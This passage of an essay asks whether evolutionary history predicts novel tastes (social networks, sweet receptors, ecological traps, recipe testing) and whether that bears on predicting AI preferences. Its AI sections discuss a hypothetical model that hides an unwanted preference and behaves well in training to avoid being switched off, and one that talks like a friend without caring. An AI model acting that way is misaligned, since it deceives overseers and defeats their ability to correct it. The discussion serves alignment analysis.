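The anthropologist Robin Dunbar made a more successful prediction, that social media would not enlarge people's circle of close friends. He based this on his social brain hypothesis from the 1990s. Primate species with a larger neocortex, the outer part of the brain, tend to live in larger groups. From this trend, Dunbar estimated a human group size of about 150. He later described personal networks as nested circles of about 5, 15, 50 and 150 people, with two larger circles of about 500 including acquaintances and 1,500 including familiar faces.

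Many people expected the internet to break these limits, since one post can reach hundreds of friends at once. Dunbar (2016), in *Do online social media cut through the constraints that limit the size*, tested this with two British surveys from 2015, one of 2,000 regular social media users and one of 1,375 people in professional jobs:

| Measure | Predicted | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook friends, social media users | 150 (range 100 to 200) | 155 |
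| Facebook friends, professionals | 150 (range 100 to 200) | 183 |
| Close friends, social media users | about 15 | 13.6 |
| People to turn to in a crisis, social media users | about 5 | 4.1 |

The two smaller circles, which matter most here, were about the same size as they are offline. They hardly varied with age, although younger people had far more Facebook friends. So the core of the forecast seems right. *Interactions between neural representations of the social and spatial environment*, a 2024 review, also concludes that social media has had little effect on the size of people's networks. It adds that people mostly use their phones to contact those they already see regularly.

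The match with 150 is weaker than it looks. With over a thousand respondents, an average of 183 is clearly different from exactly 150, and it passes Dunbar's test only because his prediction allowed anything from 100 to 200. People aged 18 to 24 averaged 282 friends, well above that range. Dunbar attributes the excess to acquaintances, whom Facebook also calls friends. This explanation is plausible, but his series of circles makes such explanations easy to find. Each circle is about three times the size of the one before, so any number between 5 and 1,500 is within a factor of about 1.8 of some circle.

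The answers about close friends are not entirely consistent either. Dunbar's respondents said, on average, that 27.6% of their Facebook friends were genuine friends. For someone with 155 friends that would be 43 people, about three times the average of 13.6 they gave when asked for a number. People with fewer Facebook friends may have counted a larger share as genuine, which would narrow the gap, but respondents evidently took "close friend" to mean different things in different questions.

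Studies of other networks have the same problem. *Modeling Users' Activity on Twitter Networks* tested Dunbar's limit on Twitter in 2011, and later researchers took its results to mean that users can maintain between 100 and 200 stable relationships. *Testing Propositions Derived from Twitter Studies* repeated the analysis in 2015 with a random sample, in which the number of replies per friend peaked at about 87 friends. A count of the people whom a user mentions by name levelled off at 71, although earlier work had put that figure at 35 to 40. *Structure and function in human and primate social networks* lists averages from Christmas card lists, wedding guest lists, phone records and email, which range from 78 to 250. Their mean is 154, very close to Dunbar's number, but venue size as well as brain size affects how many people are on a wedding guest list.

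The most serious criticism concerns the original calculation. *'Dunbar's number' deconstructed* (Lindenfors, Wartel and Lind, 2021) repeated it with more data and newer statistical methods that account for how closely species are related. The preferred analysis gives an average human group size of 69, with a 95% confidence interval from 4 to 292. Other versions give averages from 16 to 109, and one interval extends to 520. The paper concludes that this method cannot establish a limit on human group size.

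Suppose a forecaster had spread 95% of the probability over the range from 3.8 to 292, giving each doubling an equal share. The range contains log₂(292 ÷ 3.8), or about 6.3, doublings, so the doubling from 100 to 200 would have received a probability of about 0.95 ÷ 6.3, or 15%. Someone who extrapolated from other primates using this interval would therefore have had little reason to expect 150 rather than 40 or 250.

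None of this weakens the forecast about close friends, because the figures for the inner circles came from earlier studies of human friendship, not from monkeys' brains. Anyone who had read those studies and thought close friendship takes time could have predicted that Facebook would not change the inner circles. *Reflecting on Dunbar's numbers* (2025) lists time, memory, motivation and mental ability as limits on how many relationships a person can keep up, and a shortage of time alone would be enough to impose a limit. So Dunbar was right about the most interesting question, but the evolutionary part of his argument contributed the least to that success.

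In *Evolutionary Cyber-Psychology* (2009), Jared Piazza and Jesse Bering proposed using evolutionary theory to generate hypotheses about online behaviour, including dating, contact with relatives, trust between strangers and what people reveal about themselves. The underlying expectation, that people would use new tools for old social purposes, has held up well, but most people would have expected the same without the theory. Online dating sites and social networks were already large businesses in 2009, and the harder task was to predict which features would hold people's attention. Facebook introduced its Like button that year. It is now easy to describe a count of likes as a measure of status, but a count of visitors or a list of best friends would have fitted that description equally well.

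### Warnings of stronger lures

Three writers made a more general forecast between 2006 and 2010. The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller suggested in 2006 that we have met no aliens because intelligent species become absorbed in entertainment. He thought technology would always supply false cues of survival and reproductive success faster than it supplied the real thing. He expected most people to succumb and the families who resisted to outlast the rest.

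Yudkowsky's *Superstimuli and the Collapse of Western Civilization* (2007) began with reports of people who had died after playing online games for days. He argued that because companies compete for customers' attention, the market will supply the most engaging games that anyone can make and sell. In *The Acceleration of Addictiveness* (2010), the investor Paul Graham argued that technology concentrates whatever people want, including things they wish they didn't want. He predicted that the world would become more addictive in the next 40 years than it had in the previous 40.

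They were right about the direction. Smartphones had only just begun to spread in 2010, and companies have since built endless feeds of short videos that adjust to each viewer's responses. All three also saw that the pressure would come from ordinary commerce, without anyone intending harm. But none of them predicted a specific new product, and their case depends more on economics than on evolution. Graham's argument needs only the premise that companies get better at giving people what they respond to, which someone could have learned from working in television without knowing any evolutionary psychology.

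It is less clear that the lures have produced compulsion on the scale that Miller and Yudkowsky feared. The World Health Organization added gaming disorder to its list of diseases in 2018, a decision that the Centre for Male Psychology's *Gaming the System*, an opinion piece, calls reckless because the research is so messy. *Global prevalence of gaming disorder* (Stevens, Dorstyn and colleagues, 2021) combined 53 studies and estimated that about 3% of people had the disorder, or about 2% in the studies with the best sampling. That is a great many people, but the large majority evidently play without becoming ill.

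The evidence on social media gives the warnings more support. The World Health Organization's European office reported in 2024 that 11% of adolescents showed signs of problematic use in 2022, up from 7% in 2018. The pandemic fell between the two surveys, so the rise may not reflect more addictive products. Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song tried to measure compulsion more directly in *Digital Addiction* (2022), an experiment with about 2,000 American smartphone users. Some were paid to cut down, and they kept using their phones less after the payments stopped. Others could set limits on their future use, and many did. The economists estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. If that is about right, Graham was correct that people would spend a lot of time on things they would rather want less, though more than two thirds of the use has other causes.

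One of those causes is other people's use of the same product. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues (2023), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, asked American university students how much money they would need to give up TikTok for four weeks. They asked for $59 on average if their fellow students stayed on it, but would have paid $28 on average to have everyone at the university, themselves included, give it up together. Many of these students seem to stay on TikTok because the others are there, whereas Tinbergen's birds would presumably have sat on the giant blue eggs whatever their neighbours did. A forecaster who looked only for a stronger stimulus would have missed part of the reason students stay.

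## Selection history compared with knowledge of the mechanism

People who made forecasts about food, pornography and social media usually knew something about both our ancestors and living people, so it is hard to tell which knowledge helped. Animals' sense of taste allows a cleaner comparison. One forecaster can predict only from what a species and its ancestors ate, another only from the receptors on its tongue, and researchers can check both predictions against what the animal drinks.

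### Meat-eaters and sugar

In mammals, the sweet receptor consists of two proteins, T1R2 and T1R3, and it stops working if the gene for either one breaks. Cats ignore sugar, and *Pseudogenization of a Sweet-Receptor Gene Accounts for Cats' Indifference toward Sugar* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2005) traced this to a broken T1R2 gene. Mice and birds contain very little sugar, so being unable to taste it does a cat almost no harm, and selection doesn't remove the mutation. The same should be true of other animals that live on meat.

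Jiang, Josue and colleagues (2012), in *Major taste loss in carnivorous mammals*, examined the gene in 12 species and found it broken in seven, all of which eat only meat. In behavioural tests, an Asian otter with a broken gene was indifferent to sweet things, while a spectacled bear with an intact one liked them. The forecast based on selection history therefore got the direction right, though the senior author, Gary Beauchamp, called the loss of sweet taste in so many separate species "quite unexpected", according to The Local's *Meat-eating animals lose taste for sweets* (2012). The forecast was also incomplete, because some of the five species that kept the gene intact eat only meat too, as *Extensive taste loss in mammals* (2012) notes.

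A larger test followed. Wolsan and Sato (2022), in *Role of feeding specialization in taste receptor loss*, sorted the carnivorans (dogs, cats, bears, seals and their relatives) by diet. They predicted that species living on meat, fish or shellfish would lack the sweet receptor, and that species eating many plants or insects would have it. They also expected animals that swallow food whole to lack it, since such animals may hardly taste their food. They inferred the receptor's state from the genes and from behavioural tests:

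| Prediction from diet | Species without the receptor | Species with it |
|---|---|---|
| Should have lost it | 27 | 5 |
| Should have kept it | 0 | 11 |

The predictions were right for 38 of 43 species, or 88%. Guessing "lost" every time would have been right for 27, or 63%. The improvement is real but rests on fewer independent cases than the number of species, because related species often inherited the same mutation. The 27 species with losses represent only 11 separate losses, with all the cats counted as one. Other researchers had also already published much of the genetic evidence, so only some of the predictions were strictly forecasts.

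A species' diet can't show when it will lose a taste receptor. Once an animal stops needing a receptor, the gene survives until a random mutation breaks it and spreads. Wolsan and Sato estimate that the ancestors of otters began eating fish more than 8 million years ago. Several otter lineages then kept the sweet receptor for at least another 3 million years, and the North American river otter still has it. Across mammals, *Diversity and evolution of the vertebrate chemoreceptor gene repertoire* found that 63 of 117 carnivorous species lack T1R2. Carnivores lose it significantly more often than other mammals, but a prediction that a given carnivore had lost it would be right only 54% of the time.

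Wolsan and Sato (2025), in *Unexpected loss of TAS1R1–TAS1R3 umami taste receptor function in carnivorous Lyncodontini mustelids*, found that the savoury receptor, which pairs T1R3 with a protein called T1R1, is broken in the Patagonian weasel and the lesser grison. This was surprising because both species hunt rodents and other small land animals, and meat is rich in the compounds the receptor detects, so they should have kept it. Wolsan and Sato suggest that the two species descend from a swimming ancestor that ate fish, which contain much less of those compounds while alive or freshly dead. A related fossil with otter-like teeth fits this explanation.

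The suggestion may well be correct. But if a receptor survives unexpectedly, a theorist can say that the right mutation hasn't happened yet, and if it disappears unexpectedly, they can propose an ancestor with a different diet. Very few species could therefore refute the theory on their own, though the pattern across many species still could.

Predictions from genes can also be wrong. Some insect-eating bats have intact sweet-receptor genes but ignore sucrose, fructose and glucose. The red panda has an apparently damaging mutation in its T1R3 gene but can still taste sweet things.

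### The hummingbird's second sweet receptor

Hummingbirds live on nectar, so anyone reasoning from their diet would expect them to like sugar. *Evolution of sweet taste perception in hummingbirds* (Baldwin, Toda and colleagues, 2014) reports that none of the ten bird genomes examined contained T1R2, a gene for the known sweet receptor. A meat-eating ancestor of birds had probably lost it. Someone who had only looked for that receptor would have predicted that hummingbirds don't like sugar. Selection history gave the better forecast here because knowledge of the mechanism was incomplete.

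Baldwin and colleagues put the birds' remaining receptor genes into cells in a dish to find the missing part. The savoury receptors of chickens and of the hummingbird's closest relatives, the swifts, responded to amino acids, while the hummingbird's responded to sugars. When the team swapped the molecule-binding part of the hummingbird's T1R3 for the chicken's, the receptor responded to amino acids instead of sugars. Changing 19 amino acids in that part back to the hummingbird's was enough to restore the response to sucrose. *Synergism, Bifunctionality, and the Evolution of a Gradual Sensory Trade-off* later showed that the hummingbird's receptor still responds to amino acids as well.

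The team then reasoned that substances that activate this receptor should appeal to hummingbirds even if they contain no usable energy. The birds' choices can be set against the results from the cells for six substances that taste sweet to people:

| Substance | Activated the receptor in cells? | What hummingbirds did |
|---|---|---|
| Erythritol | Yes | Drank it much like sucrose |
| Sorbitol | Yes | Drank it much like sucrose |
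| Aspartame | No | Strongly preferred sucrose |
| Cyclamate | No | Strongly preferred sucrose |
| Acesulfame K | No | Strongly preferred sucrose |
| Sucralose | Yes | Rejected it |

The receptor's responses correctly predict the birds' reactions to five of the six. Assuming that hummingbirds share human tastes would have correctly predicted two, and the birds' history of drinking nectar doesn't distinguish between the six. Captive birds abandoned plain water after three or four licks, in about a quarter of a second, so they were judging by taste rather than by the effects of digestion. Only three or four captive birds took part, but wild birds in the Santa Monica Mountains behaved similarly.

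The birds shook their heads or spat when given sucralose, as they do with bitter plant chemicals, so it probably also activates a receptor that signals something unpleasant. Predicting this response would have required testing the other receptors too.

### Which monkeys taste aspartame

Aspartame is a particularly good test because no animal had encountered it before chemists made it. James Schlatter, a chemist at the drug company Searle, discovered its sweetness in December 1965. To people it is about 200 times as sweet as sucrose. In *Gustatory responses in primates to the sweetener aspartame and their phylogenetic implications*, Glaser and colleagues (1992) offered thirsty primates a choice between aspartame solution and tap water. Rhesus monkeys took 97% of their fluid from the aspartame solution at the concentration they liked best. Mongoose lemurs never took more than about 51% from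 it, roughly what they would drink if they couldn't tell the two apart.

Glaser, Tinti and Nofre (1995), in *Evolution of the Sweetness Receptor in Primates*, extended the comparison to alitame, a sweetener with a similar structure. Their results for 42 species and subspecies were unusually clear:

| Group | Number tested | Liked sucrose | Liked alitame | Liked aspartame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lemurs and a loris | 11 | All | All | None |
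| New World monkeys | 13 | All | All | None |
| Old World monkeys | 10 | All | All | All |
| Apes and humans | 8 | All | All | All |

Diet doesn't explain this pattern. Spider monkeys in the Americas and chimpanzees in Africa both eat a lot of fruit, but only the chimpanzees taste aspartame. Spider monkeys aren't generally worse at tasting sweetness, since they detect several other sweet substances at lower concentrations than chimpanzees do. A forecaster who knew only that fruit-eaters need to find sugar would have had to make the same prediction for both species.

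The receptor's shape explains this. T1R2 has a pocket that holds sweet molecules, and aspartame attaches to one point in it, site 142, through a water molecule. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Systematic analysis reveals novel insight into the molecular determinants of function*, compared the receptor across primates. All the Old World monkeys, apes and humans had one amino acid at that site, and the New World monkeys had another. Earlier experiments on human and squirrel monkey receptors had shown that this difference switches the response on or off, while a second site affects how strong the response is. *Sweet and umami TAS1R receptors*, a 2026 review, reports that researchers have now determined the human receptor's structure with electron microscopes. Aspartame and sucralose bind in the same pocket as most natural sweeteners.

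Glaser and colleagues estimated that the ability to taste aspartame arose 38 to 40 million years ago. It went unnoticed until Schlatter's discovery, as Arak and Enquist would expect of a response to something no animal had met. Glaser and colleagues suggested afterwards that the relevant part of the receptor also helped Old World primates detect sucrose, and so favoured their mental development and perhaps even the emergence of humans. Their experiments didn't test this idea, and it wouldn't have led anyone to predict aspartame.

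Knowledge of the receptor has also led to some wrong predictions:

- The three lemur species that Wang and colleagues examined have the same amino acid at site 142 as humans, but lemurs showed no liking for aspartame. Wang and colleagues suggest that lemurs might be able to taste it after all, or that other parts of the receptor matter.
- The part of the receptor that binds cyclamate is almost identical across the primates they studied, but earlier tests found that only Old World monkeys, apes and humans taste cyclamate.
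- *Characterization of the Sweet Taste Receptor Tas1r2 from an Old World Monkey* found that a squirrel monkey's receptor doesn't respond to saccharin unless it contains a rhesus monkey's T1R2, and concluded that New World monkeys can't taste saccharin. Spider monkeys, however, prefer water with saccharin to plain water.

So a list of the amino acids that touch a sweetener isn't always enough. Testing the whole receptor is safer, and testing the animal is safer still, but each step relies more on measurement and less on prediction.

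### Sweeteners found by accident

Chemists found the early artificial sweeteners by accident rather than predicting them from a theory of taste. Constantin Fahlberg found saccharin in 1879 when he noticed a sweet taste on his hands after working with coal tar derivatives. Michael Sveda found cyclamate in 1937 when a cigarette he had put down on his laboratory bench tasted sweet. Karl Clauss found acesulfame K in 1967 after licking a finger to pick up a piece of paper, and Schlatter found aspartame in much the same way while working on an ulcer drug.

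The story of sucralose's discovery is the best known and the least certain, since it depends on personal recollection. In 1976 Shashikant Phadnis and Leslie Hough were studying chlorinated sugars in London. By the usual account, Phadnis was asked to "test" a compound, misheard the word as "taste", and found it intensely sweet. Even if the story is accurate, this discovery was less accidental than the others, because the chemists had started with sugar and went on to make and compare related compounds.

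Evolutionary reasoning could have predicted that people would want a harmless, calorie-free substance that tasted sweet, though anyone who had watched people diet could have predicted this too. It gave no guidance about which chemicals would taste sweet. Chemists couldn't use knowledge of the sweet taste receptor to find them either, because biologists didn't identify the receptor until about 2001.

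Chemists did better once they had sweet molecules to compare. Because aspartame and alitame produced different responses across the primates, Glaser and colleagues inferred that the human receptor recognises each through a different water-repelling group. Two of them, Claude Nofre and Jean-Marie Tinti, had already made hybrid molecules by attaching a second such group to aspartame. One, now sold as neotame, is about 10,000 times as sweet as sucrose and more than 50 times as sweet as aspartame. This success for reasoning about the mechanism came from a long research programme rather than a single guess. The same researchers had not expected alitame to taste sweet to every primate.

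### Pictures made for one brain cell

Neuroscientists have gone further with vision, by making new pictures designed to excite particular brain cells. In 2019 Pouya Bashivan and colleagues did this in macaques, in a brain area called V4 that responds to shapes and textures. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize*, which reuses recordings of this kind, describes the steps:

1. The researchers showed three monkeys 640 grey pictures of objects such as boats, chairs and faces, and recorded how strongly the cells fired.
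2. For each recording site, they built a model that predicted the firing from the internal activity of AlexNet, an image-recognition program.
3. They had a computer generate a picture that the model predicted would produce a very strong response.
4. They showed the monkey that picture and measured the response.

Many of the resulting pictures looked like abstract patterns, and they drove cells harder than the natural-looking pictures had.

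Carlos Ponce and colleagues got a similar result in the same year without modelling the cells. They used an image generator, a program that turns a list of numbers into a picture. They showed a monkey a batch of pictures, kept the numbers for the pictures that made a cell fire most, then mixed and slightly altered those numbers to produce the next batch. After many rounds, the pictures excited the cell more than photographs did. *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity* uses this approach to study what different parts of the visual system respond to.

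Bashivan's method uses a model to forecast a cell's response to a new picture before testing the picture on the cell. Ponce's method makes no forecast about the final picture and finds it by following the cell's responses. Tinbergen and Perdeck searched in roughly this way when they altered dummy gull heads and counted the chicks' pecks. A search needs the living cell for every new picture, whereas a good model lets researchers test millions of pictures on a computer first. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, for instance, ran more than a million natural images through models of monkey cells to find those that should excite each cell most and least.

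*Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* reports an experiment that shows why the model is useful. The researchers started with the picture that a model predicted would excite a cell most, then generated a varied set of other pictures that should also excite it strongly. For comparison, they made controls by altering the original picture at random. These controls matched the original more closely, pixel by pixel, than the varied set did, but in living mice they produced only about 55% as much activity. A forecaster who judged resemblance by eye or by comparing pixels would have chosen the wrong pictures.

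Neither method uses any information about the monkey's ancestors. We can reasonably expect a primate's visual system to respond to faces and food, and some cells do respond to faces. But a single cell may respond strongly to a centipede, a truck and a bridge, as *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* notes, and no list of ancestral problems would group those three together.

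These experiments predict how strongly a cell will fire, but a monkey may not choose to look at a picture that excites a cell in V4. To predict a preference this way, researchers would have to model the cells that signal reward and work out how those signals affect the animal's choices. The same kinds of search also work on artificial neural networks, whose internal activity is much easier to record.

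### Animals that prefer the wrong thing

Ecologists face a practical version of the ice cream problem when people put new objects in animals' surroundings. In an evolutionary trap, an animal prefers something harmful to a better option that is still available. When the harmful choice is a place to live, the trap is called an ecological trap. In 2013 Bruce Robertson, Jennifer Rehage and Andrew Sih proposed that researchers could anticipate traps by studying an animal's evolutionary history, which cues it uses, how it responds to them and how new objects match those cues.

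Mayflies lay their eggs in water, which they find by looking for horizontally polarised light, meaning light whose waves vibrate mostly horizontally. Solar panels can polarise light more completely than water does. In 2010 Gábor Horváth and colleagues reported that mayflies and several other insects were strongly attracted to the panels and tried to lay eggs there. Dividing the panels with white lines, which break up the polarised reflection, made them far less attractive. Someone who knew about the cue could have predicted that the panels would attract mayflies and suggested a remedy, but knowing only that mayflies need water would have given no reason to suspect a dry panel.

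*Density dependent habitat selection in response to habitat loss* (2025) reports that young reef fish settled on dead coral, which they would normally avoid, because adults of their species were living there. Earlier computer simulations had shown that a trap combined with an attraction to one's own kind could drive a population extinct, but nobody had observed such a trap in nature. The simulations correctly predicted this general kind of trap but not the species or habitat involved, and the researchers stress that fieldwork was necessary to find it.

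The way an animal forms its preferences also affects whether it will be trapped. *Trapped by habitat choice*, which reports an evolution experiment, distinguishes three ways of choosing a habitat, and they closely resemble the three imaginary forest animals that liked sweetness, fullness or their mother's food:

| How the animal chooses | Expected result when the environment changes |
|---|---|
| It has an inborn preference | A trap can form and last a long time |
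| It prefers the kind of place where it grew up | A trap can form but is less stable |
| It settles where it is doing well | A trap is unlikely unless it misjudges how well it is doing |

A trap is less stable for animals that prefer the habitat they grew up in, because a few of them will end up in the better habitat by mistake. Their young will prefer that habitat, and more of them will survive. As with the forest animals, we couldn't tell which animals would be trapped from a record of where their ancestors lived.

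Predicting the damage is a separate task. Hale, Treml and Swearer (2015), in *Evaluating the metapopulation consequences of ecological traps*, modelled linked populations and found that traps do most harm when they are common, very attractive and very bad for the animals. A trap's attractiveness was an input to the model, so researchers still have to determine it for each species.

### How food companies find the best recipe

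Food companies have a strong incentive to predict tastes, and they rely largely on measurement. Howard Moskowitz, an American market researcher trained in experimental psychology, made many versions of a product, had large numbers of people rate them, and used the ratings to estimate which recipe people would like best. As Pope recommends, this method uses the responses of living people rather than evidence about their ancestors.

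A simple example shows how it works. Suppose tasters give ice creams with 10%, 15% and 20% sugar average ratings of 5, 7 and 6 out of 10. The simplest smooth curve through these three points is a parabola:

rating = 7 + 0.5*s* − 1.5*s*²

Here *s* is the number of steps of 5 percentage points above 15% sugar, so the three recipes have *s* = −1, 0 and 1. The curve peaks at *s* = 0.5 ÷ 3, or about 0.17, which is about 15.8% sugar. The company has not made that recipe yet, so this is a forecast that another tasting can prove wrong. With several ingredients, the curve becomes a surface, and the company looks for its highest point.

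The average rating can mislead if people have different tastes. Suppose half the tasters rate the three ice creams 9, 5 and 1, and the other half rate them 1, 5 and 9. Every recipe then averages 5, so the company might conclude that sugar makes no difference, although every taster has a strong preference. Moskowitz came to believe this was a common problem and that companies should look for groups of people with similar tastes instead of one perfect recipe.

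His best-known success came from doing so. Malcolm Gladwell recounted in *The New Yorker* in 2004 that the Campbell Soup Company hired him in the 1980s to improve its Prego spaghetti sauce. Moskowitz had the company prepare 45 versions that varied in features such as spiciness, sweetness and thickness, and had people in several cities rate them. The ratings showed that a large group liked extra-chunky sauce, which no major brand was selling. Campbell's launched one, and it sold extremely well.

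Moskowitz could discover this preference because chunkiness was one of the features he chose to vary. If a company varied only the sugar and fat in a warm custard, it would find a better custard by the same method but learn nothing about how much people would like the mixture frozen.

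## Whether the human record bears on AI

Moskowitz could serve people 45 sauces and record which ones they liked, while the aliens who guessed bear fat had only a history of human evolution. Ice cream is a warning about AI only if developers are in a position more like the aliens' than like Moskowitz's. Set out in full, the inference has three premises:

1. Nobody could have predicted human tastes in new environments from selection history.
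2. An AI's training stands to its preferences as selection history stands to human tastes.
3. Developers know little more about an AI than the aliens knew about humans.

If all three are true, developers can't tell from training what an AI will prefer in situations its training did not include.

The record on food, pornography, games and social media supports the first premise only for specific tastes. Knowledge of our ancestors was enough to predict that people would like new foods that are sweet and rich, and that men would remain the main users of pornography, but not to predict ice cream or *Minecraft*. So even if the other two premises hold, the inference shows only that developers will fail to predict an AI's specific preferences, and they might still predict its broad ones.

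### Evolution or a lifetime of learning

Pope (2023) rejects the comparison between evolution and AI training in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, because he regards ancestral hunters and modern shoppers as products of separate training runs. The "sharp left turn" is the idea that an AI's abilities could suddenly leap ahead of the good behaviour it learned in training, as some writers think happened to humans.

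Evolution changes genomes but leaves each brain to learn for itself. If a brain makes two small adjustments a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution takes one step. Evolution doesn't correct those adjustments if they lead a person away from having children. In AI training, by contrast, gradient descent directly adjusts the network that will make the choices. Pope compares evolution to a carmaker whose cars explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps, which gives other carmakers no reason to expect their cars to explode.

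Pope also prefers the comparison with human learning because humans evolved only once, whereas billions of people, each with slightly different reward circuits and surroundings, provide evidence of how rewards turn into preferences. Evolution also could not have made people want to spread their genes as such, because no ancestor had the concept of a gene, and selection can't favour a trait that nobody has. Pope once gave human learning about 60% of the weight in forecasts of an AI's values and evolution about 4%, though he later moved much of the weight to experiments on AI itself. Human learning suggests a fairly close link between rewards and values. For example, someone who grew up loving dogs is unlikely to want a world without them, however powerful that person becomes.

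One reply accepts the comparison with human learning but remains pessimistic about predicting preferences. In its thought experiment, a designer builds the first humans 100,000 years ago and chooses their inborn rewards for sensible reasons. Sugar tastes good, injuries hurt, and exploring is enjoyable because it helps people find food. The designer tests these humans on the savannah, then leaves them alone. Today they drink cola, explore imaginary worlds without leaving the house, and take drugs to suppress the hunger the designer gave them. The designer knew every reward and every learning rule but would have struggled to predict any of this in detail. That seems right, so comparing AI with human lifetime learning instead of evolution does not by itself make AI preferences predictable, although the designer's biggest mistake was to leave the humans unsupervised.

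Buckman's *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution* objects to the comparison with human learning altogether. Developers train a model and then put it to use, while people never stop learning. This difference weakens Pope's case in one respect. Pope argues that humans are a poor example of a system that forms its preferences in one environment and then acts in another, but many AI models are systems of that kind.

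Training methods have also changed since Pope wrote, and models now produce long chains of reasoning before they answer. One reader asked whether this brings back evolution's two levels, with a fast inner process that the outer one barely supervises. Another reader replied that training can adjust a model in response to what the reasoning contains, and that, unlike a newborn, a model begins each problem with everything it has already learned.

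A third comparison is with selective breeding, where, unlike in the other two, somebody chooses what to reward. The human brain's rewards are largely fixed, and some of them encourage bullying or cheating. Dog breeders could select for good behaviour around people, and most of the dogs that attack strangers unprompted belong to breeds that people selected for aggression. Even so, a dog's affection might not be safe in a far more capable animal. Superintelligent dogs might create a supernormal stimulus by replacing us with owners who play with them more.

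| | Natural selection | Dog breeding | A person's learning | AI training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it changes | Genes | Genes | The brain | The network |
| What sets the reward | Survival and reproduction | The breeder | Mostly inborn circuits | The developer |
| Who can correct it partway | Nobody | The breeder, between generations | Parents and teachers, to some extent | The developer, at any step |

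Yudkowsky and Soares also think that evolution and AI training differ greatly, but they find the differences alarming. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they note that our ancestors did better if others saw them as good friends. A human genome holds only about 750 megabytes, too little for complete instructions on when to lie, so selection produced people who really care about their friends, which was simpler. Gradient descent adjusts billions or trillions of numbers, which can store an enormous range of conversational patterns, so it could produce an AI that talks like a friend without caring.

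That argument may be right, but it rests on what gradient descent tends to build, which researchers can study directly, rather than on the human record. If training differs this much from evolution, the human taste for ice cream is weaker evidence about AI than Yudkowsky and Soares's book suggests.

### What developers know that the aliens did not

The aliens had to reconstruct the conditions in which humans evolved, while developers choose an AI's data and rewards and can keep copies of both. Developers can also read every number in the network, run it on any input, and retrain it if they dislike the result. Researchers with this kind of access made the best forecasts of hummingbirds' tastes and of brain cells' responses to new pictures.

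However, researchers can read a language model's numbers without understanding them. They have identified some parts of language models that do recognisable jobs, such as copying a person's name to the right place in a sentence. When they disabled those parts, others that had seemed to do something else took over. Someone who had examined only the first parts would have wrongly predicted that the model would fail at the task.

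Some optimists argue that developers don't need to understand everything in a network, because gradient descent adjusts every part that affects its score. If a model were secretly planning to kill its users, the plan would not improve its answers, and training would tend to remove it. This argument works for a plan that doesn't raise the score, but a bad preference could raise it. Suppose a model wants something of no value to people, and pleasing them is its best way to avoid being switched off. That preference would make it behave perfectly in training, so training would not tend to weaken the preference.

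If developers run 10,000 varied trials and see no harmful choices, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3 in 10,000, provided later use resembles the trials. At a million uses a day, that could still mean up to 300 harmful choices daily. If later use includes a kind of situation that was in none of the trials, the results set no upper limit on the rate of harmful choices in that situation.

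Some of the missing situations are ones that developers can't safely create. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), written shortly before he joined the AI company Anthropic, Carlsmith worries most about inputs that give an AI a real opportunity to act against people. The AI's good behaviour has to carry over to those inputs on the first try, and strange motives would make that harder to predict. Developers can stage a fake opportunity, but then they have to rely on the model treating it like a real one.

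A more capable system also has options that it didn't have in training. For almost all of history, nobody could eradicate a disease, so an observer would have seen no sign that people wanted to. Even thorough experiments on hunter-gatherers would not have shown them organising a vaccination campaign. Once people understood how diseases spread, they wiped out smallpox, driven by old desires such as curiosity, fear of death and concern for others. Unlike blinking, which is a fixed action, concern for others leaves people to work out what to do, and their answer changes with what they know.

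Kaj Sotala, a writer on AI and psychology, replies that ancient people would have understood the campaign, and would have cheered if they had heard of sorcerers who destroyed a disease for ever. That is probably true, and it makes the behaviour less alien, but approving of such a story would not mean they had predicted the behaviour.

Developers can also reply that capability grows in steps. If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, they can observe what it does with its new options and retrain it before building the next. This reply holds as long as the steps stay small, and people on both sides agree that a sudden jump would be most dangerous. Pope doubted that AI would repeat the human leap, but said progress could also become very fast if AIs did AI research or gathered their own training data. Developers therefore know far more than the aliens did, but they know least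 about the rare and novel situations in which a mistake would do the most harm.

### Did humans stay loyal to what selection gave them?

Sotala draws a hopeful lesson from the same history, arguing that selection never had one constant target. This contradicts the usual story, in which evolution shaped humans to spread their genes, and then humans invented contraception and stopped. England's peppered moths were mostly pale until factory soot darkened the cities, which favoured dark moths. Pale moths became common again when pollution fell. In humans, selection favoured several separate desires, including those for sex, having children and protecting them, and most people still have all of these.

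Contraception was not such a break with the past either. Foragers often limited their families by killing or abandoning newborns. Among the Ayoreo of Bolivia, anthropologists recorded 54 infanticides in 141 births. Foragers, for whom children are a burden, generally have fewer than farmers, who can put them to work. Sotala suggests that people today weigh children against their other desires much as foragers did. In one 2022 study, 78% of people either had children or wanted them. If humans kept a mixture of competing desires, an AI that developers consistently train towards one thing might keep that desire even more reliably. Sotala offers this only as weak evidence and is wary of such analogies in general.

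One reader replied that nobody had claimed the old desires would vanish. The worry is that the same desires lead to different results in new surroundings, as when people still want sex but have fewer children. Sotala accepted this weaker claim and rejected only the stronger one, that an AI's behaviour will drift until its original purpose is unrecognisable. The disagreement is therefore about how far behaviour drifts, and one species is a small sample for estimating that.

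Another reader asked what prediction from this view of evolution could turn out wrong. If someone infers which desires selection favoured from what people want today, they will find that people still have those desires. Sotala traces computer games to old desires for stories, company and a feeling of competence, but these could explain almost any popular pastime, just as nearly any game can be described as involving gathering.

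*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* goes further and calls humans an enormous success in evolutionary terms. Our genes have more than 10,000 times as many copies as those of a typical great ape species. If intelligence usually led a species to stop reproducing, we might also expect to find ruins of earlier civilisations whose builders died out.

Critics replied that selection favours genes that become more common than their rivals, whatever happens to the total population. A gene that helps its carriers breed slightly more could spread to everyone, even if each copy made every member of the species breed slightly less and the species then died out. There is also a selection effect, which the essay acknowledges, because nobody would be here to discuss the question if intelligence had ended our own line. For a forecaster, the greater problem is that the size of a population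 doesn't reveal its tastes, since humans could have reached eight billion while wanting quite different things.

### The observer 100,000 years ago

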